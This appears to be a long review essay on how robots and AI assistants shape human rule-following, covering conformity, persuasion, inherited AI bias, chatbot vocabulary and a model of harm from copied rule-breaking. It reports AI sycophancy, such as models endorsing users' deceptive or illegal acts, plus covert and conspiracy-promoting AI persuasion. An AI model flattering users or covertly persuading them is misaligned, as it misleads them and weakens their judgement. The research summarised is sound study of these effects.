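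Multiplying a Bayes factor by the odds someone gave a hypothesis beforehand gives their updated odds. After seeing a factor of 107, someone who thought the odds were 100 to one against the effect on people's own views would think it about as likely as not. Researchers conventionally call any factor above 100 extreme evidence. But a Bayes factor doesn't measure how large an effect is, and it depends on the analysis. When Jackson and Williams used a method that took participants' first ratings into account, the factor for participants' own views was about 32 instead of 107.

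A large Bayes factor also can't rule out another explanation that predicts the same results. Here, the orders themselves could explain the difference, because the two groups imagined giving different orders as well as hearing different questions. A participant who imagined ordering the robot to destroy a computer may have assumed she had a good reason, and raised her rating before considering the robot's reply. To isolate the effect of the question, researchers would need another group that imagined giving the same order and hearing a refusal or no reply.

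Jackson and Williams wondered whether participants had concluded that the computers weren't important after all, or that the robot's maker had a good reason to let it destroy them. In either case, participants would have changed their minds about the situation while still believing that people shouldn't wreck valuable equipment.

The experiments therefore give weaker support than the Bayes factors suggest to Jackson and Williams's view that talking robots should follow human norms. They do show that a short imagined exchange can change how people judge an act. Participants only read about the robot, and the researchers planned to repeat the work with real ones. The researchers also thought that software without a body might have the same effect. For example, if an employee asked a chatbot to write a fake doctor's note and it asked which dates to cover, the employee might then find such notes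 more acceptable, even if the chatbot went on to refuse.

### An AI that gives its reasons

An AI can also state a moral judgement outright. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) adapted Asch's conformity experiment to test whether people would go along with such a judgement. They gave 165 people 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. A second group answered on a video call with six confederates, who all gave the same answers. The other two groups heard what they believed was an AI, which gave one group only its answers and gave the other a sentence or two of moral reasoning as well.

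The supposed AI was a set of synthetic-voice recordings that a confederate played at the right moments. In 12 of the dilemmas, the people or the AI gave answers that the researchers considered contrary to the usual moral view.

The AI that gave reasons influenced participants about as much as the human majority did. On an index where a lower score means more conformity, the group with human confederates averaged 1.12 and the group whose AI gave reasons averaged 1.23, a difference that could easily be chance. The group that heard only the AI's answers averaged about 1.55 and conformed clearly less than the other two.

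This experiment counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the one most of the control group had chosen. Moral philosophers disagree about many such dilemmas, so a participant who changed his answer after hearing the AI's reasons may have been persuaded by a respectable argument, unlike someone who agrees that a short line is as long as a longer one.

The index is also puzzling. Venerina and colleagues describe it as the distance from answers derived from the control group, yet they treat a short distance as conformity to the people or AI who contradicted that group. This makes sense only if the reference answers were the opposite of the control group's. The researchers also compared the three influenced groups with one another, not with the control group, so the result doesn't show whether the AI that gave only answers had any influence.

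The study also does not show that reasons are especially persuasive when they come from an AI. The human confederates gave no reasons, so the study compared one AI that gave arguments with six people who gave none. Participants might have moved just as far, or further, if a person had read out the same arguments.

Participants gave each answer aloud and also on a private form. In the group with human confederates, 56% of the spoken answers differed from those on the forms, compared with 2.6% for participants who heard the AI give reasons and 0.8% for those who heard only its answers. Many people who agreed aloud with the human majority evidently did so to fit in, which is called normative conformity. People who followed the AI's reasoning mostly gave the same answer in private, so they probably took it as a good argument or as evidence of what was right.

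One participant who had heard only the AI's answers explained the difference in an interview: "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." Another, who had heard its reasons, said the AI had confirmed whether they were going in the right direction.

Social pressure on a pedestrian at the kerb may end once the others have gone, but an argument the pedestrian accepts can last longer. An assistant that explains why a minor rule doesn't apply could therefore have more lasting influence than one that only says so, although this experiment included no later measurements. The same would be true of an assistant that explains why the rule matters.

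### Several AIs that agree

A user who doubts one assistant can ask another. If several agree, the user may feel they have heard a general opinion, even if the assistants are very similar.

In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 people in Japan predicted facts about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or would commit another crime. After each prediction, they saw advice from one, three or five AIs and could change their answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

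Participants relied on a panel of AIs more when its members agreed, but not consistently more when the panel was larger. When participants had disagreed with the majority of a three-AI panel about someone's income, they switched to the majority's answer 84% of the time if all three AIs agreed and 44% of the time if one dissented. The same pattern appeared when they predicted whether someone would reoffend and whether a person at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again.

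Unanimous panels were usually right, so following them was often sensible. But participants also followed unanimous panels that were wrong. In the income task, people whose first answer was correct kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs were wrong, compared with 60% when one AI agreed with them. Differences between the cases may explain some of this gap, since the researchers didn't choose when the AIs would agree, and a profile that misleads three AIs may well mislead a person too.

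The AIs were less independent than they appeared. They were small statistical models the researchers had trained on data from the same 500 cases, and another AI had put their predictions into words. Three such AIs can share a mistake more easily than three strangers, much as the delivery robots in a fleet all repeat one company's decision.

Agreement among AIs may also create the impression of a norm. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) had people discuss charity with five AI agents that argued for giving. The agents had names, faces and occupations, and for some participants they resembled the participant in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation. Before the discussion, these participants said they would give an average of $0.23 from their pay for the study. Afterward, they said they would give $1.04. The average for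 the other participants rose from $0.16 to $0.38.

Participants whose agents resembled them also thought donating was more common and more widely approved of. One, referring to the chatbots, said, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

This pilot study had only 29 participants, all of whom talked to the agents. The agents also gave arguments for donating, which could have raised donations without any sense of a norm. Only the comparison between the two groups suggests social influence, because the agents in both argued for the same cause.

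A larger experiment gives reason for caution. In Sasaki and Inaba's *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, 480 people chatted with an AI that tried to persuade them to eat better. For most participants, a second AI joined as a fellow listener. It was sceptical at first, and either changed its position halfway through or stayed sceptical to the end.

People who had first made small talk with the second AI wanted to improve their eating habits more if it came to agree with the persuader than if it kept disagreeing. A dissenting AI made people significantly harder to persuade than if they had been alone with the persuader. The evidence that an agreeing AI strengthens persuasion is much less certain, because people with one didn't change significantly more than people who had no AI companion.

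None of these experiments involved asking people to break a rule. They suggest that users who hear the same bad advice from several assistants may resist it less than they should, and that one dissenting assistant could help them a lot.

### Assistants that take the user's side

People often tell an assistant about something they have already done and ask whether it was all right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. Sycophancy is the usual term for this tendency to agree with or flatter users too much.

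One of the cases, described by The Decoder, involves a small departure from a rule. Someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins, and asked whether that was wrong. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o said it wasn't wrong, praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park hadn't provided bins.

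In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report testing the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but on average the models said the poster wasn't at fault in 51% of them.

The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read an AI response that either supported that person or agreed with the critics. On seven-point scales, those who read the supportive response rated themselves about two points more in the right and about one and a half points less willing to apologise or put things right.

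In another experiment, 800 participants spent eight rounds of chat discussing a real conflict from their own lives. The differences were in the same direction but smaller, at about one point for being in the right and about half a point for willingness to make amends. These figures are probably a better guide to ordinary use, because people know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's and weigh one flattering conversation against everything they remember.

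Neither comparison included people who had not talked to an AI. The critical AI may have made participants more apologetic, and if so, flattery explains only part of the gap. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a way to separate the two effects. Its studies compare an AI that affirms the user's views with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and some add a third that challenges the user.

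Endorsement after the fact can't have caused the original act. It works much like the licence in the die-roll experiment, except that it removes a reason to apologise or to act differently next time. The experiments measured only what people said they intended, and only for personal disputes, where somebody else has a grievance. They didn't test acts like leaving rubbish in a park, where there is no angry friend to remind the person of the other side.

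The supportive AI also mentioned the other person, or that person's perspective, less often than the critical one did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be why users became less willing to make amends. GPT-4o's answer about the park similarly left out the other visitors and whoever had to take the bag down.

Of all the influences in these experiments, this one comes closest to setting a norm by accident. Participants rated the supportive answers as better, had more trust in the AI that gave them, and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings may therefore make them more supportive of bad behaviour without wanting anyone to behave badly. Unlike the robot at the kerb, the assistant can have this influence without breaking any rule itself, so a company that checks only whether its own machine breaks rules would miss it.

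### How strong deliberate persuasion is

The strongest evidence of how AI's words can influence people comes from experiments in which it tries to persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. The main experiments covered British policy proposals, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation.

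The toughest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They had voted on which topics to use, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by about 8 points and the AI by about 13, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics. Coaching the debaters using the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

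The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 37 at full speed. Persuasion rose with the number of claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

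In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI, talking to a professional fundraiser, or having an unrelated conversation. Compared with the unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

These figures are best treated as an upper bound on how much a single conversation could accidentally change someone's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade and gave it a strategy that earlier research had found effective. It argued only one side, on topics that experts had picked as promising. The participants were paid volunteers, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. A chatbot that mentions in passing that most people ignore a parking rule has none of these advantages. It isn't trying to persuade, and the user may not notice the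 remark.

But the bound applies to changing people's minds, and people often break rules without having their minds changed. The man looking for a parking space may already want to use the loading bay and feel only slightly bad about it. The advice in Leib and colleagues' experiment was at most 100 words long and came from a model far weaker than those that beat the debaters. It still more than doubled the excess in people's reports, probably because many participants were already tempted to lie.

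## Whether the influence lasts and reaches third parties

Most experiments on robots and AI advice measure what people do within minutes. If four people follow a delivery robot across the road on red but wait as usual the next morning, the robot has caused only four crossings. It would change how people in the town cross only if those four became more willing to cross on red when no robot is around, and other people then copied them.

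How far a habit spreads depends on how many others each person who copies it influences. Suppose robots lead 100 people to start crossing on red, and each person who picks up the habit passes it on to r others on average. The total is 100 / (1 − r), as long as r is below one. If r is 0.5, the habit reaches another 50 people, then 25, and the total approaches 200. If r is 0.1, the total is about 111, so nearly all the effect comes directly from the robots. If r is one or more, the habit keeps spreading until too few people are left to pick it up.

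Nobody seems to have measured r for a machine's rule-breaking. A cascade at a single kerb isn't enough to estimate it, because the people who crossed may go back to waiting at the next light.

### Mistakes that outlast the AI

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep an AI's bias after they stop receiving its suggestions. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue, each a grid of dark and light cells. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half, if most were light. A simulated AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples. Its suggestions were wrong for the ten samples with 40% dark cells and right for the other 50.

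In the second experiment, people with the AI misjudged 35% of those ten samples, compared with 6% for people working alone. Everyone then judged 25 more samples without the AI. Those who had used it still misjudged 18% of the samples with 40% dark cells, compared with 5% for the others, so a little under half of the AI's effect remained.

These participants also extended the mistake to new cases. Five of the later samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, which neither the instructions nor the AI had covered. People who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of the five in the direction of its error, compared with 2.2 for people who had not.

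The participants seem to have learned the AI's particular mistake. They might instead have stopped paying attention while the AI did the work, an explanation close to one Vicente and Matute consider. But inattentive people should also have done badly on samples with 60% dark cells, which were just as close to an even split, and the participants misjudged only about 2% of those.

The carry-over was even stronger in a third experiment, where the error rate was 37% with the AI's help and 33% after it was removed. Other participants did the task alone first and misjudged only 7% of the same type of sample, but their error rate rose to 37% once they had the AI's help. Practising alone first did not protect them, and neither did noticing mistakes in the AI's suggestions, which 81% of participants said they had done.

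Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people followed and inherited fewer mistakes when warned that AI can be wrong or biased. Telling people that the system was wrong 20% of the time worked better than telling them it was right 80% of the time. But people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

All these experiments tested whether the influence lasted only a few minutes later. Participants were also learning a new task, so they had no older habit to return to, unlike an adult at a red light, who has crossed roads thousands of times.

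People may also fail to notice that a machine has changed their judgement. In one experiment in Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants estimated what share of moving dots was going to the right. On each round they gave an estimate, then saw one from an algorithm that overstated the share by about 25 percentage points. Their estimates drifted upwards by about two points. They believed that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than this one, although the two had equally large effects.

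Glickman and Sharot also showed people AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of them white men. Before seeing the pictures, participants asked to choose the most likely financial manager from six faces picked the white man 32% of the time. Afterwards they picked him 38% of the time. People who had looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such change. The researchers tested everyone in the same session and say they don't know how long the effect lasts.

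### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed people for much longer. They randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

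Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a two-option question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were similar in size, each had about a thousand people, so a shift as small as the covert one would be hard to distinguish from zero.

Covert arguments may be weak, or the policy may have come up too rarely for them to matter. Either way, the experiment is informative about accidental influence, because an assistant's views on parking rules also reach users only when parking comes up. Velez and colleagues similarly think that survey experiments probably overstate the risk chatbots pose to democracy, because the experiments assign people to openly persuasive conversations that chatbots can't force anyone into.

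But the covert chatbot argued against what people already believed. Telling people that a tiresome rule doesn't matter might have a larger effect, because many of them, like the people who rolled dice for money, would already be tempted to break it. Even a shift of 1 point, if real, would amount to 10,000 in every million users.

Open persuasion also fades, but not completely. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month after people had talked with GPT-4o.

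### From one person to the next

In 1961, the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published an experiment on how long a group keeps an arbitrary norm. They used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People judging alone typically say it moves about four inches. Jacobs and Campbell had confederates say it moved about 15 inches, and the real participants then gave much higher estimates than people judging alone.

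The experimenters then replaced the group's members one at a time, starting with the confederates. Each newcomer heard the older members' estimates and later passed on a version of them to the next newcomer. Estimates stayed inflated for several generations after the last confederate left, but they gradually fell back to about what people say when alone.

Newcomers apparently mixed what they heard with what they saw. If each generation keeps 70% of the gap between the planted norm and its own impression, an 11-inch gap falls to less than eight inches after one generation and less than two after five, so the norm can disappear without anyone rejecting it.

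A norm of crossing on red might fade more slowly, because people's own impressions don't necessarily conflict with it. Someone who sees an empty road may want to cross anyway, and then a norm of waiting, set by obedient robots, would fade once the robots were gone. There is little reason to expect either norm to fade while the fleet is still on the streets, because the company keeps its confederates, the robots, in place. Fading therefore matters mainly after the company changes the robots' software.

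Glickman and Sharot built a short chain that included an AI. Fifty people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time, because relying on their slight bias helped it predict inconsistent answers.

New participants then judged the faces, saw the AI's answer each time and could change their own. Before they had seen any of the AI's answers, they chose "more sad" 50% of the time. In the final block of trials, 61% of their first answers, given before they saw the AI's, were "more sad". In a parallel chain, people replaced the AI. The second group, who had seen the first group's answers, chose "more sad" 55% of the time, and the third group learned no clear bias from the second.

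The human chain may have stopped because the second group had so little bias to pass on, but participants' beliefs about the source also mattered. When they disagreed with an answer from another person, they changed their own 11% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that people's answers came from an AI, that figure was 32%, and participants' bias did increase over time.

A habit might therefore pass more easily from a machine to a person than from that person to the next. The chain doesn't quite show this, because the researchers never gave a fresh group the answers of people who had learned the AI's bias. The opposite may be true of crossing the road. Participants in Seoul seemed to follow people more readily than robots, so a robot might lead few pedestrians across, but others might then follow those few.

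People can also change their minds without passing the new belief on. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief. Participants it had talked out of the theory wrote noticeably more accurate mock social media posts, but arguing for the theory had little effect on what people wrote. A later correction reversed the increase in belief.

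### Awards from a bot on Reddit

Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, looked for effects on third parties in a real community. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they selected 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users in 12 general-interest Reddit forums and randomly assigned them to nine conditions.

In eight of the nine conditions, the post's author received a symbolic award worth a dollar. The award came from an account that looked like an ordinary person's or from one labelled "I'm a bot, beep boop". A short message praised the author's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery. Authors in the ninth condition received nothing.

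The researchers compared what users did in the 12 hours after the award with their usual activity the week before. None of the awards led users to write more than those who got nothing. Their later contributions also generally didn't attract more votes or replies, which would have been a sign that the effect reached other people. The exception was moral praise from an apparent human, which was followed by more votes (p = 0.048).

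The bot's lottery award seemed to backfire. Users who received it made fewer contributions than those who received nothing (p = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (p = 0.009). Perhaps a random prize from a machine made users feel less appreciated for their effort, but the experiment didn't test why.

Both exceptions may be due to chance. A p-value below 0.05 occurs in about one in 20 tests even when there is no effect, and Oda and colleagues ran dozens of tests. They had planned to correct for this but reported uncorrected values after finding so little. Even counting only the eight comparisons of total words between an award and no award, the planned correction would require the smallest p-value to be below 0.00625, and the lottery result's p-value is above that. Oda and colleagues say the effect of moral praise also disappears under stricter tests.

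The experiment could also have missed real effects, because each condition had only about 270 users and activity on Reddit comes in bursts. An earlier Reddit experiment with larger groups and anonymous awards did find that awards encouraged people to contribute.

An award is also a reward rather than an example to copy. Testing imitation would have required counting how many recipients later gave awards to others. Third parties had even less to imitate, since they could see the badge but not who had given it or why. The results suggest that the effect of a small gesture from a machine doesn't easily spread through a community, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a machine visibly breaks a rule.

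### Chatbot words in human speech

The best evidence that people pick up a machine's habits in daily life comes from vocabulary. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous" much more than people did. These words soon became more common in writing, but that is weak evidence that people's own habits changed, because a chatbot may have written the text. Researchers therefore turned to unscripted speech.

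In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed 824,634 podcast episodes. They used software to keep only conversations that sounded spontaneous. To identify words typical of ChatGPT, they had OpenAI's models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, and checked which words the models added. They have since extended the study to recordings from April 2026.

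They then used a method called synthetic control to estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT. For "delve", they combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids so that their combined use closely tracked that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If "delve" became more common than this combination afterwards, the gap was their estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

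Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than estimated without it (95% interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, although the education figure could be due to chance. Use of the word fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers repeated the analysis using 28 earlier dates as false release dates and found no such rise.

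Smaller studies have found similar results. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared 22.1 million words from the same 17 science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common, five of them significantly. On average, the 20 words became roughly 23% more common, compared with about 3% for their synonyms. But many of the 20 words are rare in speech. "Surpass" more than doubled, from about 16 uses to about 39.

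*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words AI overuses had become more common in news writing, while comparable words had not. Some journalists may have used AI to write, so this is weaker evidence of a change in people's own vocabulary.

It is difficult to prove that ChatGPT caused the change in speech because ChatGPT came out everywhere at once. Something else could have changed, at about the same time, how people talk on technology podcasts, and Anderson and colleagues leave open whether they found an effect of AI or ordinary language change. ChatGPT may also have had some influence on the comparison words in Yakura and colleagues' study.

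Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the researchers randomly chose which one the chatbot would use. Participants then did unrelated puzzles for three minutes before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

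Random assignment shows that the chatbot caused this difference, though only over a few minutes. The podcasts cover years but can't show who learned the words from whom. A host who says "delve" may have picked it up from ChatGPT, from an article someone else wrote with ChatGPT, or from a guest. Yakura and colleagues simulated how a word could reach people who never use a chatbot, but they didn't trace a real case of this.

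### How "delve" went out of fashion

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then dropped below the level expected without ChatGPT. In the sample covering all kinds of podcast, it peaked at only about 9% above that level and ended about 35% below it. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed more common.

Researchers disagree about why some words associated with AI writing have become less common in research papers. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in abstracts after March and April 2024, when other researchers publicly identified them as signs of AI writing. The timing suggests that writers were avoiding them. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), an analysis of 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, instead attributes the decline to newer models that produced such words less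 often, on the grounds that only some of the well-known signs of AI writing became less common. Similarly, *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that "delve" fell in 2025 while "underscore" kept rising.

Changes in the models could explain much of the decline of "delve" in papers, because models help write them. They explain less of the decline in speech. If people had only stopped hearing the word from chatbots, their use of it should have returned to its old rate, but it fell well below that. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid the word because it made them sound like a machine. Later models used it even less than people do, which may also have contributed. If avoidance was the main cause, it seems to have reached many people who had never taken up the word.

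### Which habits spread

No experiment has varied effort, visibility, awareness and punishment together, so their roles have to be inferred from studies that differ in many other ways. The role of effort is probably the simplest. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" takes none, whereas giving up a political opinion or writing more on Reddit does. Crossing on red even saves a minute, but people who want to save it can already cross without a robot's example, as most of those who reached a red light in Strasbourg did.

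People must also be able to see or hear a habit to copy it. Thousands of listeners can pick up a podcast host's vocabulary, but only the few people at the kerb see a pedestrian cross. Someone who pads an expenses claim on an assistant's advice normally sets no example, because colleagues never see the false entry. For such private rule-breaking, r is close to zero unless people talk about it, though an assistant could still cause a lot of it by advising many users separately.

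The effect of awareness is less clear. Almost nobody in the picture game noticed the chatbot's influence, and most of the drivers who followed other cars more closely after automation had done so didn't notice its influence either. But in the tissue experiments, participants inherited the machine's errors even when they noticed them. Awareness may have reduced the use of "delve" more because people also learned that using the word could embarrass them.

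That embarrassment was a kind of social punishment for copying. Crossing on red can also bring a fine or a dirty look, but as more people do it, fewer are left at the kerb to disapprove, whereas "delve" became easier to recognise as a chatbot's word as more people used it. People also jaywalked long before delivery robots did, so it seems unlikely that anyone would stop for fear of looking like one.

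Machines may be more likely to spread tailgating than crossing on red. Tailgating takes no effort, the driver behind can see it, and nobody would think of it as robotic. Police probably punish it less often than they could. Yet people following Waymo's cars on real roads kept only slightly shorter gaps than people following human drivers, so even tailgating may spread slowly.

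## How much weight imitation should carry in three cases

How far a habit spreads is only one of the things a company would need to know before deciding which rules its machines may bend. It would also need to know how many people see each deviation, how many of them copy it and how much harm they then do. A simple formula combines these:

expected harm = d + n × Δp × h ÷ (1 − R)

Here d is the direct harm of the deviation, n is the number of people who see it, Δp is the rise in each observer's chance of deviating too, and h is the average harm of a copied act. R is the average number of further copies each copy leads to, and it must be below 1.

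Dividing by 1 − R accounts for people who copy the copiers. One person who follows the machine leads R others to do the same, they lead R² more, and so on, for a total of S = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … copies. Multiplying S by R gives R + R² + R³ + …, which is S − 1. So RS = S − 1, and S = 1 ÷ (1 − R).

Someone who judges each deviation on its own merits uses only d, while someone who also counts imitators needs the whole formula. Someone who keeps ordinary rules by default doesn't need the formula at every crossing, but might use it once to decide whether to allow a type of exception. The formula covers only harm, so anyone who uses it still has to weigh the result against the good the deviation does.

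### A delivery robot at a red light

Suppose five people see a robot cross an empty road on red, each becomes five percentage points more likely to cross on red, and R is 0.2. Nobody has measured any of these values on a real street. With them, each deviation leads to 5 × 0.05 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.31, extra crossings on red by pedestrians. The table shows what happens if a fleet deviates 20,000 times a day.

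| Δp | R | Extra crossings per deviation | Extra crossings per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.31 | 6,250 |
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 625 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 25,000 |

The figure of 20,000 is high but not absurd. According to Starship Technologies' *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026), the company's robots make more than 125,000 road crossings a day. A fleet making that many crossings would reach 20,000 deviations a day if it ignored a red light on about one in six.

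The result is proportional to Δp, so a tenfold overestimate of Δp makes the result ten times too high. A change in R matters less when R is small. Raising R from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the result by only about 14%, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the result.

Estimating harm from these figures requires another invented number, the injury rate. If one copied crossing in a million injured somebody, the first row would mean about 2.3 injuries a year, the second about one every four years, and the third about nine a year. If each deviation saved a robot 30 seconds, the fleet would save about 167 hours a day. That seems too little to justify nine injuries a year. It could arguably justify one every four years, because cities accept similar trade-offs when they set speed limits.

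### Why laboratory results don't fit the formula

Participants in the Seoul experiment were 27 percentage points more likely to say they would cross when the plainer robots crossed than when those robots waited. Using 0.27 as Δp in the first row would give nearly 34,000 extra crossings a day, but it may not be a good estimate, because participants only said what they would do.

But those participants were only imagining a crossing, and they watched three robots at once in a video designed to make the robots noticeable. Real pedestrians may not notice a robot at all. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study in which researchers walked alongside delivery robots in crowded streets, found that very few people looked down at the knee-high machines and almost nobody stopped or showed any interest. So n should count only the people who notice the robot crossing on red, who may be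 far fewer than those standing nearby.

Δp also depends on how many people would have crossed anyway. Pelé and colleagues found that 76.3% of people in Strasbourg who arrived on red crossed on red, so a robot there could raise that share by at most 24 points. The type of road matters too. A U.S. Department of Transportation study of 20 locations found that 16.76% of pedestrians crossed entirely against the signal on one-way streets, compared with 3.91% on two-way streets. The Seoul result, from a narrow one-way road, may therefore not apply to a wide road with traffic in both directions.

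The terms aren't independent either. In *Crossing at a red light*, Rosenbloom observed 1,392 pedestrians and found they were more likely to cross on red when fewer people were waiting. If a robot crosses in front of 20 people, each of them may be harder to sway than if only two were waiting. Multiplying a Δp measured with two people by an n of 20 could therefore give much too high a figure.

Multiplication gives the wrong answer when the same people see the robots repeatedly. Suppose each sighting has a 5% chance of giving a commuter the habit of crossing on red. If he sees 60 crossings over 12 working weeks, 60 × 0.05 gives a result of three, but he can pick up the habit only once. If the sightings act independently, his chance of picking it up is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, and he would probably do so within the first three weeks. The formula can also underestimate the effect, because one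 sighting might do nothing while a hundred change what he thinks is normal.

Harmless copies should count for little. If 99 in 100 of the 6,250 copied crossings are as safe as the robot's own, the company should mainly be concerned with the other 63 or so. The safe ones save pedestrians some time. The true number of unsafe crossings depends on how often people who copy a robot misjudge the road, which no experiment has measured. Later copies may also be less safe than early ones, since someone who copies a copier never saw the empty road that made the robot's crossing safe.

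So someone who counts imitators can't yet say whether the robot should wait, except near a school or a blind bend, where h is clearly high. Someone who judges the crossing on its merits will allow it if saving a minute is a good enough reason, but by Ramanayake and colleagues' standard it isn't. The default is to wait, which has some public support, at least for larger machines. In a survey of 116 people, respondents expected an autonomous golf cart to follow common traffic rules around groups of pedestrians (Golchoubian and Azad, 2025, *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*).

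The views differ most clearly at three in the morning, when there are no imitators, so n is zero and the formula reduces to d. Counting imitators then adds no reason to object, but the robot that keeps rules by default still waits.

### A car that crosses a solid line

Breaking a traffic rule is easier to justify when a car is stuck behind a stopped truck than when a robot is delivering dinner. Chris Ludwick of Waymo told The Wall Street Journal that road rules can conflict, because a driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic. Waymo's cars now drive around the truck, as a human would. International regulation involves a similar conflict. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their vehicles comply with traffic rules. A British proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) concerns a further requirement that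 automated vehicles not disrupt traffic unreasonably.

The direct harm isn't always close to zero. heise online's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic* describes a Waymo in San Francisco that crossed a solid line to overtake a group riding electric scooters and unicycles. It stayed in the wrong lane for a good 30 seconds, facing oncoming cars, until one of the riders apparently tried to steer it back. Waymo called this a one-off incident.

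When the manoeuvre goes well, the effect of copying depends on how careful the drivers behind are, and even three of them can add more risk than the manoeuvre itself. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three drivers are waiting, the car's example makes each of them ten percentage points more likely to cross the line, and R is zero because the copying stops when the truck leaves. That makes 0.3 extra crossings on average. If the car has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash and the followers are just as careful, copying adds 30% to the direct risk. If they pull out without looking and run ten times the risk, copying adds three times the direct risk.

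On the other hand, the drivers behind can usually see the truck, and many would have gone round it anyway. They have the same reason to cross as the car did, so they are less likely than the pedestrians at the kerb to conclude that the rule doesn't matter.

All three views can therefore accept a careful pass round a truck that isn't going to move, but they disagree about who should decide. Someone who judges the case on its merits can leave the decision to the car, while someone who prefers ordinary rules would want the exception settled beforehand. Engineers have been working on such exceptions for years. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, a 2012 proposal, argues that nobody would blame a driver for safely crossing the line after a reasonable wait, if the alternative might be sitting behind a broken-down car for hours. *Integrating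 Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes a system by Manas and Paschke that stores the rule with its exceptions. The system can allow a cautious pass round a stalled vehicle and record why an illegal manoeuvre in an emergency was justified.

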